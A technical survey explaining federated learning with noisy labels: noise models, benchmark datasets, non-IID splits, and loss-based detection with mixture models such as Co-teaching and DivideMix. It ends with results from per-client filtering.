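# Detecting noisy clients and mislabelled samples in federated learning with loss-based mixture models

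## Federated learning, wrong labels and uneven client data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with whoever collected it. For example, a group of hospitals can train a shared classifier for brain scans without any scan leaving the hospital that took it. Each participant, or client, trains on its own examples and sends the resulting model to a coordinator, the server, which combines the models into one. In image classification, the usual test case, an example is a picture plus a label that names its class. Some labels are wrong, which makes the shared model worse, and because the data never leaves the clients, nobody can check all the labels in one place.

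Researchers have therefore looked for indirect signs of wrong labels, often using the per-sample loss. This is the cross-entropy of the model's prediction against the recorded label, and it rises as the model gives less probability to the recorded class. Many methods fit a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the losses as draws from two bell curves, and classify the samples in the high-loss group as mislabelled. Whether they are mislabelled depends on how the labels went wrong and how much the clients' data differ.

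### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning for phones, whose photos and typed text are too private or too large to upload. Most later methods still build on its algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg). Each round of training goes as follows.

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current global model.
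2. Each selected client trains that model on its own data, typically for a few passes.
3. Each client sends its updated weights (the model's numerical parameters) back.
4. The server averages the returned weights, in proportion to the size of each client's dataset, and the result is the next global model.

In symbols, the last step is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + \dots + n_m w_m}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_m}$$

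where $m$ is the number of clients selected for the round, $w_k$ stands for the weights that the $k$-th of them returns, and $n_k$ for its number of training examples. A client with 600 examples counts three times as much as a client with 200, however many of the 600 labels are wrong.

In this exchange, the server receives only weights and a count, so it has neither the images nor the labels it would need to check for errors. Mislabelled data can therefore corrupt a local model and then the global one undetected, as Zhu and Kaggie (2025) point out in *Federated Learning and Class Imbalances*. Asking clients to grade their own labels is a weak remedy. Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026) object in *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* that a client may not know how its data compares with everyone else's, or may consider such a report private. A client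 may also falsify the report so that the server selects it more often.

### How labels go wrong

McMahan and colleagues could mostly leave label quality aside, because in their applications the labels came automatically from the user's behaviour. When a model predicts the next word, for example, the label is the word the user types next. A brain scan comes with no such label, so a person or a program has to supply one. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FNBench*, list the usual causes of wrong labels. A program may take the label from text near the image on a web page, or from an imperfect earlier model. Annotators may lack the expertise, especially when a client with a small budget hands the job to crowd workers. A client with little to gain from taking part may label carelessly, and an attacker may mislabel data on purpose. A noisy client is any client with a substantial share of wrong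 labels, whatever the reason, and that share is its noise rate.

A noise transition matrix describes where the errors go. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that an example of true class $i$ carries the recorded label $j$, so each row adds up to 1 and the diagonal holds the correct labels. Two artificial patterns dominate the experiments. Under symmetric noise, errors spread evenly over all the other classes. With four classes and a noise rate of 0.3:

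| True class | recorded as cat | as dog | as deer | as horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| dog | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| deer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| horse | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Under pair-flip noise (many papers call it asymmetric), all the errors of a class go to one other class:

| True class | recorded as cat | as dog | as deer | as horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
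| cat | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| deer | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| horse | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

At the same high noise rate, pair flips do more harm than symmetric noise. With ten classes, the true class remains the most common label under symmetric noise until 90% of labels are wrong. Under pair flips, this holds only until 50% are wrong, and beyond that a model that fits the labels accurately will predict the wrong class.

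Both matrices assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. Under instance-dependent noise, the matrix also varies from image to image, so a blurred photo of a dog is less likely to be labelled correctly than a sharp one. Real errors also depend on the image. In *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification*, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2015) collected clothing pictures from shopping sites and found that the hoodies tagged as windbreakers or jackets tended to resemble one another.

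Clients can also differ in which wrong labels they assign. In *A Second Opinion for Every Label*, Peng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) treat pair flips and symmetric noise as the two ends of a range, set by how many wrong classes a client's errors reach. In their ten-class simulation, 9 of 20 clients gave all mislabelled samples from a given class the same wrong label. When the errors of all 20 clients were pooled, however, the most common wrong label for a class accounted for only 33% of its errors on average. A single noise matrix for the whole federation would therefore have hidden the error patterns of most clients.

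### The datasets and their noise rates

Most experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as cat, truck and ship, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred. The labels are accurate enough that researchers treat them as correct. They then corrupt some of the labels with a chosen matrix, so they know exactly which ones a detector should find.

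In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training images, producing datasets with human rather than simulated errors, called CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image. One worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote reduced the rate to 9.03%. Federated experiments tend to use the "worst" set, which takes a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one. Its 40.21% noise rate is due more to this selection than to how badly people label photographs. CIFAR-100N had one worker per image, and 40.20% of its labels were wrong without any such selection. Wei and colleagues found that the errors depended on the image and clustered among classes that look alike. For example, workers mixed up about 20% of the snake and worm images.

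Clothing1M, which Xiao and colleagues collected from shopping sites, has a million images in 14 classes. A program labelled an image with a class if the seller's text contained keywords for that class and no other. Compared with labels the researchers refined by hand for a small portion of the images, 61.54% of the automatic labels were right and 38.46% were wrong. The survey *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) gives the error rate as about 38.5%. Jiang and colleagues report 39.46%, often rounded to 39.5%, which looks like a subtraction error.

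A single class can differ greatly from these averages. In the part of Clothing1M with both kinds of label, *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) counts 149 correct and 1,185 wrong labels in one class, and most of the detection methods it compares did no better there than random guessing.

### Which clients, and which samples

Detection involves two separate tasks, finding the noisy clients and finding the mislabelled samples (individual pairs of image and label). The server can act on suspect clients, for example by giving them less weight in the average, but only a client can act on its own mislabelled samples, because they never leave it.

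The same two measures apply to both questions. Call whatever the detector flags as noisy a positive. Precision is the share of positives that really are noisy, and recall is the share of everything noisy that the detector flags:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

For clients, $TP$ (true positives) is the number of noisy clients that the detector flags, $FP$ (false positives) is the number of clean clients that it flags, and $FN$ (false negatives) is the number of noisy clients that it misses. For samples, they are the numbers of wrong labels flagged, correct labels flagged and wrong labels missed. Precision and recall need to be read together, because a detector that flags every sample has perfect recall but a precision of only 40% on data with 40% wrong labels. Counting clean items as the positives gives different figures for the same flags,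 so a reported precision needs a note saying which convention it uses.

Both measures also require the true labels. These are available for every sample when the noise is simulated, and also in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. In Clothing1M they are available only for the small hand-checked portion, so papers usually report the final model's accuracy on that dataset and include little about detection.

### Uneven client data

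If every client's data were a random draw from one common pool, the clients would differ only by chance. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or IID. Client data is usually non-IID, and Li, Diao and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos*, sort out the ways in which it can differ:

- **Class mix (label skew).** Clinics in the southern hemisphere may see more skin cancer than clinics in the north.
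- **Appearance (feature skew).** People write the same word in different hands, and one hospital's scanner produces different images from another's.
- **Dataset size (quantity skew).** One client has ten times as many examples as the next, drawn from the same distribution.

Their classification also includes clients that give different labels to the same features. This is a fair description of label noise, but their benchmark focuses on the other differences and uses the labels as given.

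Real federated datasets are hard to obtain for privacy reasons, and researchers cannot control how uneven the clients' data is. They therefore split a public dataset among simulated clients. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such splits may miss the complications of real data.

The oldest method of simulating uneven client data divides a sorted dataset into shards. McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits by label, cut the list into 200 shards of 300 images, and gave two shards to each of 100 clients, so most clients had images of only two digits. With otherwise identical settings, one of their networks reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds on an even split and in 229 rounds on the shards.

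A Dirichlet split is less extreme. The Dirichlet distribution produces random proportions that add up to 1, and its parameter alpha controls how equal they are. *Benchmarking Data Heterogeneity Evaluation Approaches for Personalized Federated Learning* (2024) describes a version in which the experimenter draws one set of proportions for each class and divides that class among the clients accordingly. A lower alpha makes the clients' class mixes more uneven. In *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*, Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) split CIFAR-10 among 30 clients. With alpha = 1000, every client had all ten classes in equal measure, while with alpha = 0.03 some clients lacked certain classes. Jiang and colleagues use alpha values of 0.5 and 1.0. Drawing a single set of proportions for the whole dataset, instead of one per class, varies how much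 data each client has without changing its class mix. To vary appearance, Jimenez and colleagues add random noise to the features, with a strength that rises from client to client.

*FedCorr* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) adds a Bernoulli draw to the Dirichlet split. The Bernoulli draw gives each client each class with probability $p$. A Dirichlet draw with parameter alpha then divides the images of each class among the clients that have it. The parameter $p$ controls how many classes a client has, and alpha controls how evenly clients share each class. On CIFAR-10 with $p = 0.3$, a client has three classes on average. This procedure also makes dataset sizes uneven across clients.

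### Simulating noisy clients

Xu and colleagues also supplied a common recipe for the noise. Each client $k$ receives a noise level $\mu_k$:

$$\mu_k = b_k\, u_k, \qquad b_k \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\rho), \qquad u_k \sim U(\tau, 1)$$

Here $b_k$ is 1 if the client is noisy, which happens with probability $\rho$ (rho), and 0 if it is clean. $U(\tau,1)$ means $u_k$ is equally likely to take any value between $\tau$ (tau) and 1, so $\tau$ is the lowest noise level a noisy client can have. The client then replaces the labels of a randomly chosen fraction $\mu_k$ of its samples with labels drawn at random from all the classes, including the true one. With ten classes, a tenth of the replaced labels therefore stay correct, and the true noise rate is 0.9 times the nominal level.

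Take ten clients with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images each, $\rho = 0.4$ and $\tau = 0.5$. Suppose the draw makes four clients noisy:

| Client | Noise level | Labels replaced | Wrong labels (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.55 | 2,750 | 2,475 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 3,500 | 3,150 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 4,000 | 3,600 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 4,750 | 4,275 |
| the other six | 0 | 0 | 0 |

That makes 13,500 wrong labels in 50,000, or 27%. Suppose a detector flags clients 1, 5, 8 and 10. Three of its four flags are right, and it found three of the four noisy clients, so precision and recall for clients are both 75%. Suppose it then searches only the four flagged clients and flags 10,500 samples, of which 9,450 are wrong. For samples, precision is 90% and recall is 70%. Even a perfect search of those clients could not have raised recall above 82%, because the detector had classified client 3 as clean and so did not search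 the samples containing its 2,475 wrong labels.

The recipe makes noisy clients easier to detect because clean clients have no wrong labels, while noisy ones have a great many when $\tau = 0.5$. Jiang and colleagues instead increase the noise rate in equal steps from client to client, from 0 up to 0.4 or 0.8. Nearly every client is then noisy to some degree, so the threshold between clean and noisy clients is a matter of choice. Later simulations also make a client's label errors depend on which classes it has.

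### Telling uneven data from wrong labels

Label counts alone can't always distinguish a client with an uneven class mix from one with labelling errors. For example, one client's images might be 70% dogs and 30% cats, all correctly labelled. Another client might have equal numbers of each but label 40% of its cats as dogs. Its labels would also be 70% dog and 30% cat, because the mislabelled cats add 20 percentage points to the 50% that are correctly labelled dogs.

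Losses can cause the same confusion. Under the small-loss criterion, samples with a low loss are treated as probably labelled correctly, on the assumption that wrong labels produce higher losses. But a correct label can produce just as high a loss if the model has rarely been trained on that kind of image, and in a non-IID federation some clients have almost only such images.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, plain FedAvg reached 93.1% accuracy with clean labels and an even split. Label noise with $\rho = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.5$ lowered accuracy to 81.2%. Adding an uneven split with $p = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 10$ lowered it further to 67.8%, a drop of 13.4 points, compared with 11.9 points from the label noise alone.

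Tsai and colleagues scored each client by the accuracy of its returned model on test data held at the server. Scores fell when clients had fewer classes or more wrong labels, and Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot distinguish the two causes. The distinction matters because, in their experiments, leaving out clients with few classes lowered the global model's accuracy, whereas leaving out heavily mislabelled clients raised it.

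## Fitting mixture models to losses on a single dataset, 2018 to 2020

Researchers first developed loss-based detection on single datasets, with all the images and labels in one place. In most experiments, a neural network fits the correct labels well before the wrong ones, so for a while its losses can be used to tell them apart.

### Why networks fit correct labels first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) assigned random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then declined as they fitted the random ones. The networks first learned patterns that many images share and only later memorised individual labels, an order known as the memorisation effect.

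The same researchers trained 100 networks from different random starting points for one epoch (one pass through the data). The networks consistently classified many real images either correctly or incorrectly, while differences between images were much smaller with random data. Real datasets therefore contain easy and hard images even when every label is correct, which later makes wrong labels harder to detect.

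Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that early learning followed by memorisation also occurs in a linear classifier, provided the data has nearly as many dimensions as samples. They explain this through the gradient, which sets the direction of each training step. Each sample pushes the model towards its recorded label, and the push is stronger when the model gives that label a lower probability.

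Suppose that of 100 photographs of cats, 80 are labelled cat and 20 are labelled dog. During training, each photograph pushes the model towards its label with a strength equal to 1 minus the probability the model gives that label. An untrained model gives each class a probability of 0.5, so the total push is 80 × 0.5 = 40 towards cat and 20 × 0.5 = 10 towards dog, and the model learns to recognise cats. Once it gives cat a probability of 0.9, the push is only 80 × 0.1 = 8 towards cat and 20 × 0.9 = 18 towards dog. If the photographs were identical, the model would settle at a probability of 0.8 for cat. Because they differ, it can use details peculiar to the 20 mislabelled photographs, and with enough training it fits their labels too.

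The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) notes that with more than two classes, wrong labels can also push the model in different directions and partly cancel out. Pair flips all push it towards the same class, so they cancel less than symmetric noise does.

### Co-teaching and the small-loss criterion

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, used the memorisation effect to choose training data. Early in training, a network given an image of a dog labelled "cat" will usually predict "dog", so the loss is high and the small-loss criterion rejects the label. Co-teaching applies this criterion using two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. It follows these steps for each mini-batch (the small group of samples used in one training step).

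1. Each network computes the loss of every sample in the mini-batch.
2. Each network selects a fraction $R$ of the samples, those with the lowest losses.
3. Each network takes a training step on the samples that the other one selected.

The fraction shrinks over the first epochs:

$$R(T) = 1 - \tau \min\left(\frac{T}{T_k},\, 1\right)$$

Here $T$ is the epoch, $T_k$ is 10 in the main experiments, and $\tau$ is the noise rate, which Han and colleagues assume is known. When 45% of labels are wrong, each network keeps 77.5% of a mini-batch in epoch 5 and 55% from epoch 10 on. Keeping nearly all samples at first does little harm because the networks have not yet begun to memorise errors.

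When a network selects its own training samples and trains on a wrong label, the loss of that sample falls, so the network is likely to accept it again. The exchange addresses this problem because two networks with different starting weights make somewhat different mistakes, and each can reject some of the wrong labels that the other accepted.

On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, Co-teaching reached 74.0% test accuracy, compared with 48.9% for ordinary training. With 45% pair flips, it reached 72.6%, compared with 49.5%. At 20% symmetric noise the gain was smaller, from 76.3% to 82.3%, and another method, which estimates the noise transition matrix, reached 84.6%.

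Co-teaching needs a good value for $\tau$. On MNIST with 45% pair flips, setting $\tau$ to the true noise rate gave 87.6% accuracy, and setting it to half that rate gave 66.7%. Discarding more samples, at 1.25 times the true rate, raised accuracy to 97.9%, but at 1.5 times accuracy fell to 69.5%, probably because too few samples remained. In practice nobody knows the noise rate in advance, so Han and colleagues suggest estimating it on separate validation data.

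### When a low loss indicates a correct label

Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) prove in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* that the small-loss criterion works under certain conditions. They consider an ideal network that has learned the noisy data perfectly without memorising individual samples. For an image of true class $i$, this network outputs row $i$ of the noise transition matrix $T$. A correct label $i$ therefore has a loss of $-\ln T_{ii}$, while a wrong label $i$ on an image of class $j$ has a loss of $-\ln T_{ji}$. The correct label has the lower loss whenever $T_{ii}$ is the largest entry in both its row and its column.

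For the four-class matrices in the previous section, and for a pair-flip matrix with a higher noise rate, the losses are:

| Noise | Loss of a correct label | Loss of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| symmetric, rate 0.3 | 0.36 | 2.30 |
| pair flip, rate 0.3 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| pair flip, rate 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

At the same rate of 0.3, pair flips leave a much narrower gap between the losses of correct and wrong labels than symmetric noise does. At 0.6 the order reverses, and selecting low-loss samples would favour mislabelled ones. Gui and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10, where some wrong labels had lower losses than correct ones under pair flips at rates of 0.5 and 0.6. Their second theorem shows that the ordering holds for a real network if it approximates the ideal one closely enough. Their analysis does not cover noise that depends on the individual image.

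The guarantee also holds only between samples with the same recorded label. Suppose 70% of trucks in a ten-class dataset have wrong labels, spread evenly over the other nine classes, and 40% of deer are labelled horse. A correctly labelled truck then has a loss of $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$, and a deer labelled horse has a loss of $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$. Any single loss threshold for the whole dataset that rejects the mislabelled deer would also reject the correctly labelled truck.

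Gui and colleagues therefore ranked losses separately within each recorded class. They also averaged each sample's loss over the epochs, because single-epoch losses fluctuate widely. With 40% noise between similar classes in CIFAR-10, ranking by class raised the share of correct labels among the selected samples from 92.0% to 95.0%. It made almost no difference with symmetric noise.

### Estimating the probability that a label is correct

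Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, removed the need to know the noise rate. They fitted a mixture model to the losses of all the training samples, with one component for correct labels and one for wrong labels. The density of a loss $\ell$ is

$$p(\ell) = \lambda_0\, p(\ell \mid 0) + \lambda_1\, p(\ell \mid 1)$$

where component 0 has the lower mean and counts as clean, component 1 counts as noisy, and the weights $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ add up to 1. The weight of the noisy component serves as an estimate of the noise rate. Bayes' rule then gives the clean probability of a sample with loss $\ell$:

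$$p(0 \mid \ell) = \frac{\lambda_0\, p(\ell \mid 0)}{\lambda_0\, p(\ell \mid 0) + \lambda_1\, p(\ell \mid 1)}$$

Suppose that both components are Gaussian. The clean one has mean 0.3, standard deviation 0.2 and weight 0.7, and the noisy one has mean 2.0, standard deviation 0.6 and weight 0.3. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded class, each loss corresponds to one such probability:

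| Loss | Probability given to the recorded class | Weighted clean density | Weighted noisy density | Clean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.189 | 0.019 | 0.91 |
| 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.003 | 0.050 | 0.06 |

The clean probability changes sharply between the two components. When the network's confidence in the recorded class falls from 50% to 37%, the clean probability falls from 0.91 to 0.06. A clean probability near 0 or 1 therefore does not mean that the network had high confidence in its classification of the image.

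The means, spreads and weights come from expectation-maximisation (EM), an algorithm that starts from a rough guess and alternates between two steps. The expectation step computes, for each sample $i$ and component $k$, the probability $\gamma_{ik}$ that the sample belongs to the component:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\lambda_k\, p(\ell_i \mid k)}{\lambda_0\, p(\ell_i \mid 0) + \lambda_1\, p(\ell_i \mid 1)}$$

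The maximisation step then re-estimates the mean, variance and weight of each component, counting each of the $N$ samples in proportion to these probabilities:

$$\mu_k = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{ik}\, \ell_i}{\sum_i \gamma_{ik}} \qquad s_k^2 = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{ik} (\ell_i - \mu_k)^2}{\sum_i \gamma_{ik}} \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \gamma_{ik}$$

In the example, a sample with a loss of 0.7 counts as 0.91 of a sample towards the clean component and 0.09 towards the noisy one. Arazo and colleagues repeat the two steps ten times after every epoch. Neither step uses information about which labels are really wrong.

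They use the probability $w$ that a sample is mislabelled to correct its training target, which becomes $(1-w)$ times the recorded label plus $w$ times the network's own prediction. They combine this with mixup, an existing technique that trains on blends of two images and their labels, making individual errors harder to memorise.

### Beta or Gaussian components

Arazo and colleagues chose beta distributions instead of Gaussians. After some training, most correct labels have losses close to zero, with a tail of higher values, and a symmetric bell curve fits this shape badly. A beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1 and can be lopsided. They divide all losses by the largest one, so that they fall in this range, and model each component with a density proportional to

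$$\ell^{\,\alpha-1} (1-\ell)^{\,\beta-1}$$

Their maximisation step converts the weighted mean and variance into the two shape parameters:

$$\alpha_k = \mu_k \left( \frac{\mu_k (1-\mu_k)}{s_k^2} - 1 \right) \qquad \beta_k = \frac{\alpha_k (1 - \mu_k)}{\mu_k}$$

For a clean component with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, this gives $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 7.2$, a density that is highest at zero and decreases as the loss increases. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would put 16% of its probability below zero, even though losses cannot be negative.

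Beta and Gaussian components can be compared by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, Arazo and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.98 and a final classifier accuracy of 86.6% with beta components, compared with 0.94 and 83.5% with Gaussians.

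A year later, Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) went back to Gaussian mixtures in *DivideMix*. They found that the beta mixture tended to produce flat distributions and failed under asymmetric noise, and that a Gaussian mixture could adapt better to sharply peaked losses, though they published no AUC figures for the comparison. The two findings are compatible, since Arazo and colleagues tested under symmetric noise with a different training procedure. Most of the federated methods adopted the Gaussian mixture.

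### How DivideMix works

DivideMix discards the labels it classifies as unreliable but keeps their images, rather than adjusting the label of every sample. It then uses semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled images together. Like Co-teaching, it has two networks.

1. Both networks train on all the data for a few epochs, the warm-up.
2. At the start of each later epoch, each network computes the loss of every sample, and EM fits a two-component Gaussian mixture to those losses.
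3. Samples with a clean probability of at least 0.5 keep their labels. The rest become unlabelled images. (At the highest noise rate tested, the threshold is 0.6.)
4. Each network trains on the division that came from the other network's losses.
5. For a labelled image, the training target is a weighted average of the recorded label and the network's prediction, and the clean probability is the weight on the label. For an unlabelled image, the target is the average prediction of both networks.

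Suppose an image has the label cat and a clean probability of 0.91, and the network predicts 50% cat and 50% dog. The target in step 5 is then 95.5% cat and 4.5% dog. DivideMix sharpens such targets to raise the probability of the leading class, and then applies a form of mixup.

Li, Socher and Hoi use two networks for the same reason as Han and colleagues, to keep a network from reinforcing its own mistakes. To test the benefit, they trained a single network on its own divisions of the data and compared it with one network from the usual pair. Training a second network improved accuracy only modestly. In the last epochs, the network from the pair was 0.2 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise and 2 points more accurate on CIFAR-100 with 90%.

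Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *SemiNLL* that DivideMix divides the samples only once per epoch, so errors can still build up within an epoch. Their variant divides each mini-batch just before training on it. On CIFAR-100 with 80% noise, this raised accuracy from 43.3% to 58.1%, but at noise rates up to 60% the gain was under one percentage point. A version with only one network and a different semi-supervised method reached 60.0% at 80% noise, so a second network was not essential at that rate.

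### Warm-up and the confidence penalty

The mixture model can separate the labels only if the network has learned enough to predict the correct ones and has not yet memorised many of the wrong ones. According to *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025), selection gets worse if the warm-up is too short, because the network underfits the correct labels, or too long, because it overfits the wrong ones.

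The right length for the initial training period depends on the data and the training method. DivideMix uses 10 epochs for CIFAR-10, 30 for CIFAR-100 and only one for Clothing1M, where training starts from a network already trained on other images. Arazo and colleagues use 30 epochs without mixup and 105 with it, because mixup delays memorisation. They also recommend a high learning rate (large training steps) during this period. Later tests found that the useful period can disappear in federated training.

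Asymmetric noise also shortens the period of warm-up in which losses separate correct labels from wrong ones. Li, Socher and Hoi switched 40% of the labels in certain CIFAR-10 classes to a similar class and found that ten epochs of ordinary warm-up left the network overconfident. Most losses were close to zero, including those of many wrong labels, so the mixture model had little basis for separating them.

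Their remedy, the confidence penalty, rewards uncertain predictions during the warm-up. It subtracts from the loss the entropy of the prediction:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. With two classes, a prediction of 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.06, while one of 70% and 30% has an entropy of 0.61. The network therefore gains less from becoming very confident, and the losses spread out enough for the mixture to fit two groups. The penalty applies only during the warm-up.

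### Accuracy on the standard datasets

The main comparison in *DivideMix* gives the following test accuracies (%) on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten epochs:

| Method | Symmetric 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% | Asymmetric 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 82.7 | 57.9 | 26.1 | 16.8 | 72.3 |
| Arazo and colleagues | 93.8 | 91.9 | 86.6 | 68.7 | 86.3 |
| DivideMix | 95.7 | 94.4 | 92.9 | 75.4 | 92.1 |

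The symmetric noise rates are nominal, as in Xu and colleagues' recipe, so only 72% of labels are wrong at the 80% setting. When 80% of labels were actually wrong, the accuracy of the main version of Arazo and colleagues' method fell from 86.8% to 46.3%. Their variant for extreme noise reached 74.1%, and DivideMix reached 79.8%.

The differences in accuracy were smaller on Clothing1M, where the label errors are real. Ordinary training reached 69.2%, the method of Arazo and colleagues 71.0%, and DivideMix 74.8%. Arazo and colleagues found that their network fit the wrong labels in this dataset after a single epoch of fine-tuning, which left the mixture model little difference in loss to separate them from the correct ones.

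Wang and colleagues reran several of the methods. On CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, DivideMix reached 89.3% accuracy and Arazo and colleagues' method reached 70.6%. DivideMix had also led in the earlier results, but by a smaller margin. Co-teaching reached 27.6%, no better than ordinary training, and with 20% noise it reached 67.7%, well below ordinary training's 83.5%. Its advantage in the original experiments evidently depended on the network and training settings.

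These accuracies measure whole training procedures, of which detection is only one part. DivideMix also benefits from semi-supervised learning, and both mixture methods benefit from mixup. The clearest evidence for the mixture itself is a test in which Arazo and colleagues kept mixup but gave every sample the same fixed weight. Accuracy with 80% noise dropped from 86.6% to 74.6%, so estimating a separate probability for each sample helped. All these results come from large pools of data, and DivideMix loses accuracy when clients run it separately.

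### Where the losses mislead

A two-component mixture always returns two components, even if every label is correct, so a high-loss component does not prove that a dataset contains wrong labels. The mixture may instead split the samples into easy and hard ones, and the hard ones are then called noisy. Arazo and colleagues acknowledge that the losses in a nearly clean dataset do not form two groups. They expect their model to classify almost all samples in such a dataset as clean, but some errors remain, and the network then replaces correct labels with its own wrong predictions. On CIFAR-100 with no added noise, final accuracy was 74.4% with mixup alone and 66.2% with their full method.

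Correct labels can also have high losses when a class is rare or difficult. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) examined Co-teaching with 20% instance-dependent noise on DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images in which one class dominates. In the dominant class, correct labels had clearly lower losses than wrong ones, and Co-teaching kept nearly all the correct ones. In two of the rarer classes, correct labels had higher losses than most wrong labels. Rejecting high-loss samples in those classes would remove good examples from classes that already have few.

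*Manifold DivideMix* (Fooladgar, To and colleagues, 2023) describes the same bias towards easy classes in mixture-based selection and reports that it is most noticeable early in training. Liu and colleagues point out that even when the selected labels are correct, they tend to belong to samples the network already predicts well, so it learns little from them.

Some images have no correct label because they belong to none of the dataset's classes. Fooladgar and colleagues cite a hand check of WebVision, a dataset of images from the web, in which about 70% of the images were labelled correctly, 5% belonged to another class in the dataset, and 25% belonged to none of the classes. DivideMix can discard the label of an image in this last group, but it then predicts a new one from the same classes.

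Wrong labels can have low losses once the network has memorised them. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) tracked this effect during ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise. It used the F-score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, to measure how well the loss separated correct from wrong labels. At the best of three thresholds, the score fell from 0.49 at epoch 10 to 0.29 at epoch 60, as recall dropped from 0.41 to 0.18. Even the early score was poor, which suggests that instance-dependent noise is hard to detect from losses at any stage.

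Deliberately chosen wrong labels can reverse the usual order of learning. In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) trained a network on correctly labelled data and recorded over many epochs how badly each possible label fitted each image. They then picked the pairs of image and wrong label with the worst fit, and gave those images those labels. These images tend to be typical of their class and far from the boundary with other classes, and similar images often receive the same wrong label, so the errors form clusters that a network can learn as a pattern. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels changed this way, the wrong labels had lower losses than the correct ones by epoch 5, and the two groups later became almost indistinguishable.

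Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the last epochs shows the effect:

| Method | Symmetric 40% | BadLabel 40% | Symmetric 60% | BadLabel 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 64.8 | 55.7 | 41.4 | 35.7 |
| Co-teaching | 84.7 | 55.5 | 58.0 | 13.0 |
| DivideMix | 94.7 | 57.7 | 94.6 | 16.2 |

At 60%, both detection methods did far worse than ordinary training, presumably because they kept the wrong labels and discarded correct ones. Careless annotators are unlikely to produce such errors. An attacker could, but would need the true labels and a trained network to choose the errors.

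Zhang and colleagues also developed a defence, Robust DivideMix. After the warm-up, it changes each label slightly in the direction that increases the loss. This raises the losses of wrong labels more, lifting them above those of correct labels, so a mixture model can separate the two again. In later epochs, the method updates its division only if the fitting algorithm converges quickly, which they take as a sign that the losses really form two groups. Robust DivideMix reached 73.3% accuracy with 60% BadLabel noise, but with 40% asymmetric noise it reached only 84.0%, against 93.5% for the original DivideMix.

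## First attempts to filter labels across separate clients, 2020 to 2022

The simplest way to bring the mixture model into federated learning is to have each client run DivideMix on its own data. Xu and colleagues tried this while developing FedCorr. After 20 warm-up rounds of FedAvg, each selected client ran DivideMix for 20 local epochs. For comparison, they also ran it on the pooled data with the same pattern of wrong labels. On even splits, the test accuracies (%) were:

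| Dataset and noise | DivideMix, pooled data | DivideMix, per client | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no noise | 95.6 | 78.0 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ρ = 0.8, τ = 0.5 | 94.4 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| CIFAR-100, no noise | 75.6 | 45.9 | 72.4 |
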